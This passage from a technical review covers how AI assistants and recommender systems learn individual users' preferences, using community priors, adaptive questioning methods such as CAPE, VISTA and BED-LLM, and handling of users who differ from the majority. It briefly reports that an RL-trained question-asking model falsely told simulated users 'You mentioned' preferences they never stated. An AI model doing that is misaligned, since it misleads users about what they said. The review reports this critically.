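On the two datasets of real people's choices, which are the more relevant ones, even VRF beat the shared model by only 1.4 to 2 percentage points in its developers' own tests. The large gains come from simulated users, whose tastes fit the assumption of a few shared dimensions by construction. However, VRF's probabilities on PRISM were considerably more accurate than the shared model's, and a system needs accurate probabilities to choose good questions.

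### When the prompt already describes the user

A language model can also personalize a response from a description of the user in its prompt. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested whether learned user parameters add anything in that case. The task was to explain why a product or business would suit a particular person, using data from Amazon, Yelp and Google. A language model wrote 64 candidate explanations based on a summary of the person. Each method picked one, and the researchers scored it by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a text from the user's review.

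Researchers fitted PReF, LoRe, VPL and other methods to each user's past data, then replaced each user's personal parameters with another person's. The average score of the selected explanations changed by at most 0.0008 for every trained method. On the Amazon data, PReF's selections scored 0.260, while a method that selected almost at random scored 0.196. The personal parameters therefore accounted for about 1% of PReF's advantage over that method, and the part of the model that all users share accounted for the rest.

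Ma and colleagues' explanation is that all 64 candidates were already personalized, because the language model was given the user's summary before writing them. In their account, picking the best candidate then took much the same judgment for every user. In Shenfeld and colleagues' human study, by contrast, GPT-4o was given no information about the volunteers, so their weights were the only personal information available.

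The finding covers a single task, and no person judged the explanations. The comparisons used to fit the parameters didn't come from people either. Ma and colleagues constructed them from ROUGE-L scores, treating the explanation that overlapped more with the user's own text as the preferred one. The fitted parameters may therefore have contained little about anyone's tastes. If so, swapping them would make almost no difference, whatever the prompt said.

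## How do AI assistants use population data to choose what to ask?

An assistant can also skip comparisons and ask people directly about their preferences, such as how much detail they want, what tone they like, and whether jokes are welcome. A direct answer settles one preference almost completely. But a task can involve dozens of possible preferences, most people care about only a few of them, and they won't answer many questions before getting help.

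Language models are bad at learning a user's preferences if they are simply told to ask. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) told 21 models from 2024 and 2025 to find out a simulated user's preferences before solving a problem for that user. The models could ask up to five questions but asked about one and a half on average. In 29% of the combinations of model and task, their solutions suited the users worse than solutions written with no attempt at personalization. When the researchers fixed the number of questions, asking more helped on social reasoning but hurt on mathematics and science.

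In PrefDisco, a user's profile lists the criteria that matter to that user for a given problem, with a preferred level from 1 to 5 and a weight for each. A language model grades how well a response matches each preferred level, and the response's score is the weighted average of the grades. If a user gives technical jargon a weight of 0.7 and empathy a weight of 0.3, a response with grades of 5 for jargon and 2 for empathy scores 4.1.

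### Learning which preferences go together

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPE, which several PrefDisco and LoRe researchers later developed. Like the hierarchical prior, CAPE uses correlations between preferences. For example, someone who wants formal definitions may also want a structured format and no jokes.

CAPE learns these links in advance from the complete profiles of earlier users. For each criterion *c*, it fits a linear regression that predicts a user's preferred level from their answers about other criteria:

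$$v_c = \beta_c\cdot z+\varepsilon$$

Here *v* is the preferred level, β holds the learned weights and ε is random noise. The list *z* records which of the other criteria the user has answered questions about, and their answers. With 15 criteria per problem, each regression has 29 weights. There are about 400 criteria, so the total is roughly 12,000 weights, compared with eight billion for the language models discussed below.

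Suppose the regression for humor predicts a level of 3 plus 0.8 times the user's level for conversational tone minus 3, with the subtraction done first. A user who answers 5 for conversational tone gets a prediction of 4.6 for humor, and one who answers 1 gets 1.4. In an example from Bose and colleagues, CAPE follows an answer of 5 with a question about humor and an answer of 1 with a question about formal definitions. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile, including criteria the questions didn't cover, and a separate language model writes a response to fit that profile.

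Bose and colleagues tried several rules for choosing the next question, among them uncertainty sampling and information gain. For the regression model, they define the information gain of criterion *c* as the expected fall in the variance of the predictions for all the other criteria:

$$I(c)=\sum_{c'\neq c}\Big(\text{Var}[v_{c'}]-\mathbb{E}_{v_c}\,\text{Var}[v_{c'}\mid v_c]\Big),\qquad \text{Var}[v_{c'}]=z^{T}\Sigma_{c'}z+\sigma^2$$

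where Σ is the uncertainty about the regression's weights and σ² is the variance of the noise. This formula has a weakness. In a linear regression with a given noise level, Σ depends on the inputs in the training data and not on the values that the regression predicts. So the score doesn't reflect how well an answer about tone predicts a taste for humor, which is what makes the question useful. The noise term doesn't shrink either, however much the user has revealed. Information gain was the best rule on the validation data for only one of four benchmarks, and versions of uncertainty sampling were best on the other three.

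### What five questions added

The four benchmarks are sets of medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems from PrefDisco, with 50 simulated users for each problem. The users cared about two to four criteria on average. In the table, 0 is the score of a response written without information about the user, and 100 is the score of one written with the user's full profile.

| Benchmark | Untrained language model | Average profile, no questions | Reinforcement learning | CAPE |
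|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 22.3 | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 29.1 | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| SocialIQA (social) | 31.4 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 18.2 | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |

CAPE scored between 77% and 87%, compared with 55% to 76% for reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement-learning system, an eight-billion-parameter language model practiced asking questions and received a reward based only on the final response. That reward is a single number for all five questions, so it doesn't show which of them helped. With 15 criteria there are 360,360 possible sequences of five questions, so finding good ones by trial and error is slow. On the mathematics problems, the trained model asked every user the same questions.

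In a variant where the simulated users gave fuller answers, the trained model began its questions with "You mentioned" and attributed preferences to users who had never stated them. The simulated users accepted this. A real person would probably have objected, which would have exposed the fault during training.

The average profile, which assigns every user the mean preferences of earlier users and asks no questions, is a much stronger baseline. It scored 72% to 82% and beat reinforcement learning on three of the four benchmarks. CAPE scored 4 to 6 points higher than the average profile after asking five questions. Bose and colleagues report that reinforcement learning needs 2.5 to more than 15 times as many questions as CAPE to reach the same score. The largest ratios come from SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA, where the trained model did worse with five questions than a system that asked none.

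Choosing the questions well made even less difference. Adaptive selection closed 24% of the remaining gap after five questions, and random selection closed 21%. Random selection needed six questions to match that 24%, so the adaptive rules saved about one question. On the original five-point scale, the best adaptive rule scored 0.01 better than random selection on every benchmark, which is within the normal variation between trials. Bose and colleagues conclude that what the system infers from an answer matters far more than which question it asks. When they removed the learned links between preferences, scores stayed close to the average profile's score, no matter how many questions the system asked.

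This differs from Houlsby and colleagues' replays on the sushi dataset, where choosing the questions helped about as much as using community data. One reason may be the small pool, since five random questions already cover a third of the 15 criteria. Another may be the weakness in CAPE's information-gain formula.

The test users were also probably not new. Bose and colleagues held out a fifth of the problems for testing but do not report holding out any users. PrefDisco draws the users for all its problems from one pool of 100 personas. If CAPE's 50 users per problem came from that pool, nearly every test persona also appeared in the training data. The same persona's preferences differ from problem to problem, so CAPE could not have just memorized them. But the experiment is better evidence that the learned links apply to new problems than that they apply to new people.

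Language models generated both the personas and their preferences, so CAPE learned which preferences go together in model-generated data rather than in data from people. The average profile's high score also comes from this generated data. Real people's preferences might vary more, which would make the average profile less useful and asking questions more useful.

### A value profile from survey answers

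Xu, Adams and colleagues (October 2026) introduced VISTA, which learns from real people's survey answers. They used the responses of 5,652 American and British participants in the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, politics, immigration and trust. Each participant had answered about 130 of 226 questions, which the researchers rewrote as choices between opposing statements. They reserved 848 participants for testing, so the test users here were new to the system.

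Like variational preference learning, VISTA uses an encoder to summarize a person's answers. The summary, called the person's value profile, is a Gaussian over 32 numbers. VISTA also includes Kim and Kim's remedy for encoders whose output doesn't depend on the user. A second network converts the profile into a small change to a language model's internal activations, which shifts the model's choices toward those the person would make. VISTA can reuse the profile for many later requests, whereas CAPE starts again with each problem.

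VISTA chooses each question for what its answer should reveal about the person's answers to a set of target questions. For a candidate question with answer *c* and a target question with answer *t*, it estimates the mutual information between the two:

$$\sum_{c,t}p(c,t)\,\log_2\frac{p(c,t)}{p(c)\,p(t)}$$

To get the probabilities, it draws 64 possible profiles from the person's current distribution and predicts how someone with each profile would answer. The prediction models come from the training respondents.

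Ranking questions by how much information they provide about the target can give a different order from ranking them by information about the user's profile. Suppose a profile has two independent parts, whether a person is religious and whether they trust science, and each is a 50–50 guess. For each part, the assistant can ask a question that 90% of people with the trait and 10% of people without it answer "yes", so each question provides 0.53 bits about the profile. The target is a moral question to which 80% of religious people and 20% of others say yes. The religion question provides 0.17 bits about the target, and the science question provides none. VISTA would therefore ask about religion, while a rule based only on information about the profile would score both questions equally.

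### When to stop asking

VISTA stops asking questions when the best remaining one scores less than a fixed fraction of the best first question's score. Xu and colleagues set this fraction using a separate group of respondents. If it were a tenth and the first score were 0.17 bits, VISTA would stop once every remaining question scored below 0.017 bits. People whose answers quickly become predictable therefore get shorter interviews. But the rule doesn't weigh the value of an answer against the user's effort, which Boutilier and colleagues had proposed doing for film ratings.

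The main competitor was computerized adaptive testing, the standard method for shortening questionnaires. In the version tested, it places each person on a single scale at a position θ and models the chance of a "yes" to question *j* as

$$P(\text{yes})=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta-b_j)\big)$$

where *b* is the position at which people are evenly split and *a* is how sharply the question separates people on either side. It asks the question expected to pin down θ best and, by a common standard, stops when the standard error of θ falls below 0.30.

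Both systems could ask each person up to ten questions from a pool of 131, and the researchers tested how well each system predicted eight of that person's other answers. Results are given as a share of the improvement that comes from having all of a respondent's available answers. VISTA reached 43.5% of that improvement after one question and 70.1% after two. It stopped after 8.1 questions on average, at 93.5%, and continuing to ten brought no significant gain. Adaptive testing stopped after 6.7 questions at 31.2%, or reached 42.2% with the best of five stopping thresholds. The appendix lists somewhat lower figures for adaptive testing, with a maximum of 34.8%.

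Adaptive testing stopped early because it had precisely measured θ, a person's position on one scale. But that position gives little information about the person's views on 15 different topics. A stopping rule based on remaining uncertainty works well only if it measures uncertainty about what the interview is meant to learn, and VISTA's rule comes closer to doing so.

The percentages make the improvement sound larger than it was. VISTA's lead over the best version of adaptive testing was 1.65 percentage points of accuracy. If both systems' shares refer to the same improvement, using all the answers raised accuracy by only about three points. In a separate experiment with all the available answers, the steered language model matched 64.9% of a person's other answers, compared with 63.3% when it used the average profile. Without the language model, VISTA's value model did much better, at 78.9%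 against 72.7%. Steering the language model with a profile therefore lost much of what the survey revealed about a person.

The systems that Xu and colleagues tested on simulated food preferences differ both in how they choose questions and in how they learn from answers. Xu and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy to the choice of questions, because all systems were equally accurate before the first question. But differences in how the systems learn from answers couldn't affect accuracy until there were answers to learn from. A fairer test would give VISTA's encoder the questions that adaptive testing selected.

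On PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans about medicine, science and their general beliefs about the world, the two systems tied. Adaptive testing was ahead after three questions and VISTA after ten. VISTA stopped after about a quarter of the 33 questions in the pool, with 62.5% of the improvement. Adaptive testing never reached the required precision, so it asked nearly all ten questions it was allowed and reached 58.3%. The difference between the two systems' results was not statistically significant. On the simulated food preferences, adaptive testing's stopping rule worked well, ending the interview after 10 comparisons instead of VISTA's 14.7, with a similar share of the improvement each system could achieve.

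### Imagined people as the committee

A system can also try to do without population data. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) relies on what a language model has already learned about people. To learn someone's taste in films, the model writes a varied set of short descriptions of possible users. It discards those that conflict with the person's answers so far, gives the rest equal probability and proposes some multiple-choice questions. It then estimates how each imagined user would answer each question.

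The system asks the question with the highest information gain, calculated the same way as in BALD. It would therefore skip a question about ice cream, whose answer is hard to predict but reveals nothing about a person's taste in films. The imagined users are in effect a committee like Birlutiu's, but no answers have been collected from them.

Choudhury and colleagues tested the method mainly on the game of 20 Questions. With GPT-4o as the player, it identified 93% of the animals, compared with 45% when the model made up its own questions. For film preferences, they simulated 200 users and allowed five questions. The recommendations suited the users better than those from plain prompting, but by a smaller margin than in the game. The advantage was clearest when a different kind of model played the user, which is closer to working with real people.

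The method's weak point is the set of imagined people. When the researchers asked a model 200 times for a famous person who fitted some clues, it mostly gave the same few names, such as Vincent van Gogh. Models also proposed candidates that contradicted earlier answers. When the researchers removed both the step that checks candidates against those answers and the measures that add variety, GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%.

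Asking for varied descriptions and giving each the same probability prevents a few favorites from dominating, but the system then has no estimate of how common each taste is. If 90% of real users like thrillers and 10% like silent films, one description of each would count equally. The system could estimate those proportions from earlier users' answers.

### What earlier respondents' answers add

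In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) also use a language model, but train it on data from earlier respondents. They write each person's questions and answers as one text, in random order, and train the model to predict each answer from the ones before it. The model never represents the person explicitly. To choose a question for someone new, it simulates possible answers and picks the question expected to leave the least uncertainty about the answers to a set of target questions, much as VISTA does.

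The researchers used three datasets. OpinionQA contains real people's answers to 1,498 political questions, another contains students' answers to mathematics problems, and the third is a version of 20 Questions in which a language model supplied the answers for 800 objects. They tested on people and objects absent from the training data, with 20 candidate questions and five target questions in each trial. On all three datasets, the trained model with chosen questions predicted the target answers better than an untrained model with random questions or a model that chose questions by their similarity to the targets.

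With the same trained model, chosen questions had the largest advantage over random ones when the person's answer to a target was unusual. For answers shared by fewer than 30% of the population, the relative gain in accuracy was five times the gain for all targets on OpinionQA, and more than ten times on the other two datasets. Part of the difference arises because predictions of unusual answers start from a low accuracy, so a small improvement is a large percentage. The pattern still fits CAPE's results, in which the average profile already served most preferences well and questions could add little. Simulating several questions ahead also beat choosing one at a time in every comparison, by a margin that was not negligible.

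Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what the earlier answers add, having tested the same selection rule with different models on 20 Questions. Questions chosen with the trained model did much better than random ones, while those chosen with the untrained model did worse than random, by almost 15% on the targets with unusual answers. The untrained model's estimates of its own uncertainty were evidently too poor to guide the choice. A third model, trained to predict answers by a different procedure, gained almost nothing from the rule. Earlier answers therefore help a system choose questions only if its training turns them into reliable probabilities.

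That test used objects rather than people. BED-LLM shows that a model can choose good questions in a similar game without further training if it filters its hypotheses carefully. Guessing games suit such a model because its training text contains a lot about animals and famous people. The text contains much less about how a person's opinion on immigration relates to their trust in science, which survey data can show.

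## What happens when the new user differs from the community?

Suppose everyone in the community likes strong noise reduction and the new user hates it. The user's answers will eventually correct the system's estimate, though perhaps only after more questions than anyone would be willing to answer in one session. But if the user cares about something that the model can't represent, more answers won't help. Both errors look the same at first, because the system keeps predicting the wrong choice, but they need different remedies.

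### A confident prior in the wrong place

Take a single weight, for stronger noise reduction. The community prior has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.04, and the new user's true weight is −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each answer as a noisy measurement of the weight with a variance of 1. The estimate is again an average weighted by precision, and the prior's precision is 1/0.04 = 25, so the prior counts as much as 25 answers. After *n* answers, the expected estimate is

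$$\frac{25\times 1+n\times(-1)}{25+n}=\frac{25-n}{25+n}$$

After ten answers, the expected estimate is 0.43, so the system still predicts that the user will like stronger noise reduction. The expected estimate reaches zero only after 25 answers. If the prior had the same mean but a variance of 1, the expected estimate would be (1 − *n*)/(1 + *n*), which reaches zero after one answer.

Real comparisons carry less information than these measurements. When two settings are one unit apart, a user with a weight of −1 still picks the stronger one 27% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, bringing the most probable weight to zero then takes about 108 comparisons from the narrow prior and four or five from the wide one.

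The system's uncertainty does not show that the new user differs from the community, because in this simple model the posterior variance depends on the number of answers and not on their content. After ten answers, the posterior standard deviation is 0.17, but the estimate is off by 1.43. A system that stops asking questions once its uncertainty is low might stop here.

The gap between predictions and answers is a better warning. If the prior were right, the average of ten answers would have a standard deviation of 0.37 around 1, so an average of −1 is more than five standard deviations away. Xu and colleagues, who built VISTA, suggest using a similar signal in future work. Their system can measure how well a person's answers fit the population's patterns, and could ask more questions of people whose answers fit badly.

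Narrow priors come from communities whose members agree. If many similar people have answered many questions, the EM algorithm finds little disagreement among them and little remaining uncertainty about each, and the initial guess *C*₀ has little effect. The resulting prior suits another member of the same community. But a new user with a weight of −1 is ten standard deviations from the mean, which is practically impossible under a Gaussian prior.

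The result also depends on which earlier users happen to be sampled. If one person in 30 dislikes noise reduction, a random sample of 30 earlier users has a 36% chance of including nobody who does. If it includes exactly one, with a weight of −1, the variance rises from 0.04 to about 0.17. The estimate for a new user with the same dislike then becomes neutral after about six answers instead of 25.

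### Priors that give way sooner

The simplest remedy is a wider prior, but it makes estimates for typical users less accurate. Before a typical user answers anything, the community mean is already a good estimate, with an average squared error of 0.04. If the system uses a prior variance of 1, it gives the first noisy answer as much weight as the prior, which raises that error to 0.26.

A heavy-tailed prior, such as Student's *t* distribution, has a peak like a Gaussian's but falls off much more slowly on either side, so it influences the estimate less when the user's answers are far from its center. Suppose the prior is a *t* distribution centered on 1, with a scale of 0.2 and three degrees of freedom, and the user's answers average −1. The most probable weight is still 0.94 after one answer and 0.77 after three, but it drops to −0.27 after four and −0.78 after ten. The estimate stays near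 the community's value while the disagreement could be noise, then moves quickly toward the user's answers.

The third option is to model the community as a mixture of types. Suppose the system has learned that 97% of people have weights near 1 and 3% have weights near −1, with a variance of 0.04 within each type. Three answers from a new user that average −1 raise the probability that the user belongs to the rare type from 3% to 87%.

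The table compares these priors by the average squared error of the estimated weight after ten answers. Typical users' weights vary around 1 with a variance of 0.04.

| Starting estimate | Typical user | User with a weight of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 0.04 | 0.03 | 2.05 |
| Gaussian, variance 1 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Heavy-tailed | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Two types | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| None (own answers only) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

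The wide Gaussian nearly triples typical users' error, but it reduces the unusual user's error so much that the average over everyone improves if more than about 3% of newcomers are like that user. The heavy-tailed prior barely raises typical users' error here. The mixture performs best, but only because earlier users included some like the unusual user. It would pull the estimate for a newcomer with a weight of −3 toward −1, much as the narrow prior pulls estimates toward 1.

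Both also have drawbacks that aren't shown in the table. With either, the posterior is no longer Gaussian, so the system needs an approximation after each answer. With a mixture, the system also has to estimate each type from only some of the earlier users, which is a serious limitation with forty weights and few users.

The closest evidence from real measurements is Gu and colleagues' work on the vision test. The prior learned under mixed conditions protected against a bad mismatch, and its improvement was only 0.3 decibels smaller than the matching prior's. Lee and colleagues found that a prior with several peaks made their reward model more accurate for new users, but they reported averages, which don't show whether unusual users gained more than typical ones.

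### Preferences the model cannot express

A model with a fixed set of basis rewards effectively has zero prior variance for every preference outside that set. The 25 in the formula above becomes infinite, so the estimate will not change no matter how many answers the user gives.

LoRe can't represent a user who dislikes everything its basis rewards measure, because the user's weights on those rewards can't be negative and must sum to one. Suppose the two basis rewards are brevity and formality, and response A scores one point higher than response B on both. The difference in reward is then 1 whatever the weights are, so LoRe predicts a probability of 0.73 that any user will choose A, no matter how many answers that user has given. A user who dislikes both qualities, with a weight of −1 on each, would choose A with a probability of only 0.12.

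Bose and colleagues describe another system, PAL, with a similar restriction. One version of PAL represents each person's ideal response as a weighted average of a few prototypes, again with non-negative weights that sum to one. This version can't represent someone whose ideal lies outside the range of the prototypes.

If the weights can take any value, as in PReF, the system can learn a weight of −1 for both basis rewards. But suppose a user likes jokes and neither basis reward measures humor. If two responses are equally brief and formal but only one is funny, every set of weights predicts even odds of the user preferring either one.

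The system may partly capture the user's preference for humor through a related feature. If jokes mostly appear in informal responses, it can learn a negative weight on formality. If humor has a correlation of −0.6 with formality and none with brevity, formality accounts for 36% of the variation in humor, and the system can't capture the other 64%. The user gets informal responses, some without jokes, and the system still underrates funny formal ones.

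One remedy is to give each user's reward a personal term with a small prior variance, which the system fits only to that user's answers. The system can then learn a preference outside the basis, though slowly. Birlutiu's hierarchical model already has some of this flexibility, because it attaches a weight to every sound and the initial guess *C*₀ can give each weight some variance. But the personal term should be zero for a typical user, so it would mostly fit the noise in that user's answers. Like a wider prior, the term therefore makes early errors larger for typical users.

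### New combinations and new criteria

Barreto and colleagues write that their reward features can represent a person even if the training data doesn't reflect that person's preferences. Their main experiments support a narrower claim, that the features can represent new combinations of attitudes toward properties the training raters also cared about. Every simulated user, whether a rater or a new user, either liked or disliked each of the same 13 properties, which allows 8,192 different users. The training data had 60 raters, so almost all of the 500 new users had a combination of likes and dislikes that no rater had. But in the default setup, a rater disliked any given property with a probability of 30%, so the training data contained plenty of examples of both attitudes.

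Even for these users, accuracy leveled off. With 32 learned features, it rose from about 70% after ten answers to 76.6% after 30 and 79.0% after 90. The simulated users never contradicted themselves, so a model with the right features should come much closer to 100%. Barreto and colleagues expected properties that depend on meaning, such as the share of synonyms, to be the hardest to learn. Missing or inaccurate features would explain why later answers improved accuracy so little, although training the weights for a limited number of steps may also have contributed.

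The researchers also tested a mismatch between raters and new users by fixing the chance that a new user liked each property at 65% and varying it among the raters. The mismatch worsened the predictions of a single shared model much more than those of the personalized one. This test again changed how common each attitude was, not what people cared about.

A better test of the claim used existing reward models as simulated users, eight for one dataset and ten for another. These models had not been built from a common list of properties. The researchers held out one model at a time, learned features from the others' choices, and fitted the weights to 50 answers from the held-out model. In most cases, the personalized model did as well as the shared model or significantly better, so learned features carry over to some unfamiliar preferences.

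However, the reward models had all been trained on human preferences and tended to agree with one another, so Barreto and colleagues kept only the questions on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. A person with unusual criteria could differ from the community much more than these models differed from one another.

### Who bears the cost

Average accuracy can hide large errors for a few people. Researchers on recommender systems use the term "grey sheep" for people whose preferences agree only partly with other people's. Matrix factorization is a method that describes each person by weights on a few shared patterns of taste. Gras, Brun and Boyer write in *Can Matrix Factorization Improve the Accuracy of Recommendations* that it is accurate on average but consistently fails some users. *Identifying Grey Sheep Users in Collaborative Filtering* attributes such failures partly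 to the assumption that preferences are consistent across users.

Kowald, Muellner and colleagues (2021), in *Support the underground*, scored listeners on the music website Last.fm by how closely the ranking of the artists each one played matched the ranking for all listeners. They then compared the 2,074 least mainstream listeners with an equal number of others. Four standard recommendation methods were all less accurate at predicting how often the least mainstream listeners played a track. The errors for this group were 4% to 7% larger, a modest but statistically significant difference.

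The gap might be wider on a real service. Unusual listeners made up half of the data in this experiment, but only about 16% of the pool the researchers selected from. But even a simple method based on average play counts had 3.6% larger errors for the unusual group, so some of these listeners' habits may just be harder to predict.

Among listeners with unusual tastes, fans of ambient music received significantly better recommendations than fans of hard rock and similar genres. The ambient group was also the most likely to listen to the other groups' music. Recommendation quality seems to depend on whether a person's taste overlaps with that of others in the data, not only on how far it is from the mainstream.

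None of this demonstrates negative transfer, in which other people's data makes predictions worse than they would be without it. An unusual listener might get poor recommendations with the community's data and even worse ones without it. Showing negative transfer requires a comparison with a model that uses only that listener's own data.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for language-model preferences in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. On a dataset called Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models stood in for users. User 8 agreed with the majority vote on only 33% of the questions. The table gives the share of each user's choices that each of three kinds of model predicted correctly. The pooled personalized model learns from everyone's answers and also learns a separate description of each user.

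| User | One shared model | Pooled personalized model | Own data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

For user 8, the shared model did much worse than guessing. The pooled personalized model helped, but a model trained only on user 8's own data did better by 14 points. This is negative transfer, although user 8 was simulated. Pooling lowered user 5's score by three points and raised the other six users' scores. Using only each user's own data would lower the first seven users' scores by almost six points on average. The best policy would be to switch only users 5 and 8 to models trained on their own data, but the system would first have to identify them.

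Other methods distributed the errors differently across users. Variational preference learning had the same accuracy as the shared model for all eight users, as one would expect if its encoder had collapsed as Kim and Kim describe. Group preference optimization, which trains a network to predict a person's choices from a few examples, had an accuracy of 0.81 for user 8 but below 0.50 for users 2 and 7.

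Whether pooling helps also depends on the amount of data. Dong and colleagues used a second dataset, P-SOUPS, whose simulated users have opposite tastes by design. When they trained on 1,000 comparisons, the pooled personalized model was right 55% of the time, while separate models were right 74% of the time. With 10,000, the pooled model did better, at 83% against 79%. A pooled model needs data to learn how people differ, and until it has enough, pooling people with opposite tastes can make predictions less accurate for everyone.

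### Falling back on the user's own data

Despite these results, the community's data can help with a user who seems unusual, because most newcomers would answer far fewer than 1,000 comparisons. In a test with new users on Personal-LLM, Dong and colleagues found that fine-tuning the shared model on 30 of the newcomer's own comparisons lowered accuracy from 74% to 71%. With 300 comparisons, accuracy was only 72%. Using the model of the most similar existing user was no better than using the shared one. Group preference optimization reached 83% after 30 comparisons, because it had learned from earlier users how to generalize from a few answers.

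Barreto and colleagues found the same danger with far fewer answers. Their personalized model fitted a newcomer's weights without a prior learned from other users' weights. After five answers, it predicted 58.9% of the newcomer's choices, while a shared model that ignored those answers predicted 62.6%. With ten answers, the personalized model did better than the shared one. A system that uses features learned from the community can therefore still do worse than one that doesn't personalize at all if it relies too early on a person's own data.

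Fine-tuning on one person's preferences can also damage a model's other abilities, though the fine-tuning data seems a more likely cause than the personalization. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that scored 0.92 on a safety benchmark. After they trained it on the preferences of individual users in the P-SOUPS dataset, it scored 0.82, a loss they call a personalization tax. One shared model trained on the same dataset scored 0.70.

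Some recommender systems separate users with unusual tastes, called grey sheep, from the rest. Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett found that a clustering algorithm can identify grey sheep, and that these users can reduce the whole system's accuracy, depending on how the data is distributed. *A session-based song recommendation approach involving user characterization* (2020) describes a tourism recommender that serves grey sheep from their own profiles and everyone else from clusters of similar people. Typical users lose little if the system sorts people correctly. But the method's results come from a simulated scenario, it needs descriptions of both users and items, and it helps little with someone who has answered only a few questions.

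### Weighting earlier users by how well they predict

A system can adjust how much weight it gives each earlier user after every answer, instead of deciding at once whether a newcomer belongs with the community. *Active Multitask Learning with Committees* (Xu, Tang and Jebara, 2019) does this for many tasks learned at the same time. Each task has a committee of its own model and the models of all the other tasks. The members start with equal weights, and the committee's prediction is the weighted sum of their scores. The system is more likely to ask for the true answer when that sum is close to zero.

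After it gets an answer *y*, coded as 1 or −1, the system computes each member's loss, ℓₘ = max(0, 1 − *y* *s*ₘ), where *s*ₘ is the member's score. It then updates the weights:

$$\tau_m \leftarrow \frac{\tau_m\,e^{-C\ell_m/\lambda}}{\sum_k \tau_k\,e^{-C\ell_k/\lambda}},\qquad \lambda=\sum_k \ell_k$$

Here *C* is a number that sets the speed of the adjustment, not the covariance matrix. For example, a committee might have three models, each with a weight of 1/3. The newcomer's model is still untrained, so its score is 0 and its loss is 1. One earlier user's model confidently predicts the right answer and has a loss of 0, while another's favors the wrong answer and has a loss of 1.5. With *C* = 2, the adjustment changes the weights to 0.26 for the newcomer's model, 0.57 for the model that was right and 0.17 for the one that was wrong.

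If no earlier user predicts the newcomer well, the weight gradually moves to the newcomer's own model as it improves, so the system needs no separate test for unusual users. The same weights could replace the equal weights in Birlutiu's Committee criterion, so that disagreement among people unlike the newcomer would count for less.

One of the three test datasets came from 15 email users, each with a personal spam filter. The committees reached an average accuracy of 87.1% after 321 labeled emails in total, while separate filters reached 82.3% after 1,189. The method also shares labeled examples directly between similar tasks, so the gain doesn't come from the weights alone.

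The researchers reported only averages, so the results don't show how much the method hurts typical users or helps unusual ones. It probably hurts typical users somewhat when answers are noisy, because a mistaken answer takes weight away from the earlier users who most resemble the newcomer. A mistake does the most harm when there are only a few answers. A smaller *C* reduces this risk but makes the system slower to adapt to someone unusual.

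### Moving too far from the majority

A system can also make the opposite mistake and treat a person as more unusual than they are, as VISTA's results on PrimeX, the survey of Americans' opinions and beliefs, show. Xu and colleagues separated the answers that matched the most common response (majority views) from those that didn't (minority views). Steering by the person's own profile instead of the average profile raised accuracy on minority views by 11.2 percentage points but lowered it on majority views by 3.7. Since 62% of the answers were majority views, the net gain was only two points.

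The same person can hold a common view on one question and an unusual one on the next, so the loss isn't confined to a separate group of people. Someone with unusual beliefs about the world may still have ordinary opinions about medicine. If the system infers a general tendency from the unusual beliefs and applies it everywhere, it will get some of the ordinary opinions wrong.

Even after the gain, VISTA predicted only 24.4% of minority views correctly. It still predicted the common answer in most cases where the person disagreed with that answer. Putting the person's answers in the language model's prompt instead raised accuracy more on minority views, by 15.4 points, but lowered it by 7.8 points on majority views. On the World Values Survey, VISTA gained 6.4 points on minority views, and its loss of 0.3 points on majority views was not statistically significant.

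VISTA already limits this error on PrimeX by moving each person's profile part of the way back toward the average. If *z* is the person's profile and *z̄* the average one, it uses

$$\bar z+s\,(z-\bar z)$$

where the researchers chose *s* on a separate group of respondents. At *s* = 0 everyone gets the average profile, and at *s* = 1 the system applies the person's profile in full. A smaller *s* should protect people's common opinions at the expense of their unusual ones. Because a single value applies to every question, it can't do well on both. Xu and colleagues suggest that future systems detect the questions on which steering is likely to hurt and leave the model's answer alone there.

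## Which differences do the chosen questions fail to find?

A new user's answers can correct a misleading starting estimate, but only if the system asks about the preference it has wrong. A rule that scores questions by how much earlier users disagree gives a score near zero to any question on which they agree. If a new user disagrees with them on such a question, the system may never ask the question that would reveal the difference.

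### Three questions for an unusual user

Suppose four earlier users all have a weight of 1 on noise reduction, while their weights on treble are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The community prior has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.04 for noise reduction, and a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for treble. The two weights are uncorrelated in the prior because the four users all feel the same about noise reduction, so their data can't show which other tastes go with disliking it. The new user likes treble (weight 1) but dislikes noise reduction (weight −1).

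Each question in the pool compares two settings that differ by one unit in one of the two attributes. The table shows how the scores change if the user always picks more treble. The Committee criterion uses γ = 1. Variance reduction uses the short form *p*(1 − *p*)*d*ᵀ*Ĉd*, so its scores are on a different scale.

| Treble answers so far | Committee: noise reduction | Committee: treble | Variance reduction: noise reduction | Variance reduction: treble |
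|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.008 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.008 | 0.194 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.008 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.128 |

Under either rule, the first four questions are all about treble. The estimated treble weight rises to 0.88, which is close to the true value. The estimated weight on noise reduction is still 1, so the system predicts a 73% chance that the user will prefer the stronger setting, when the real chance is 27%.

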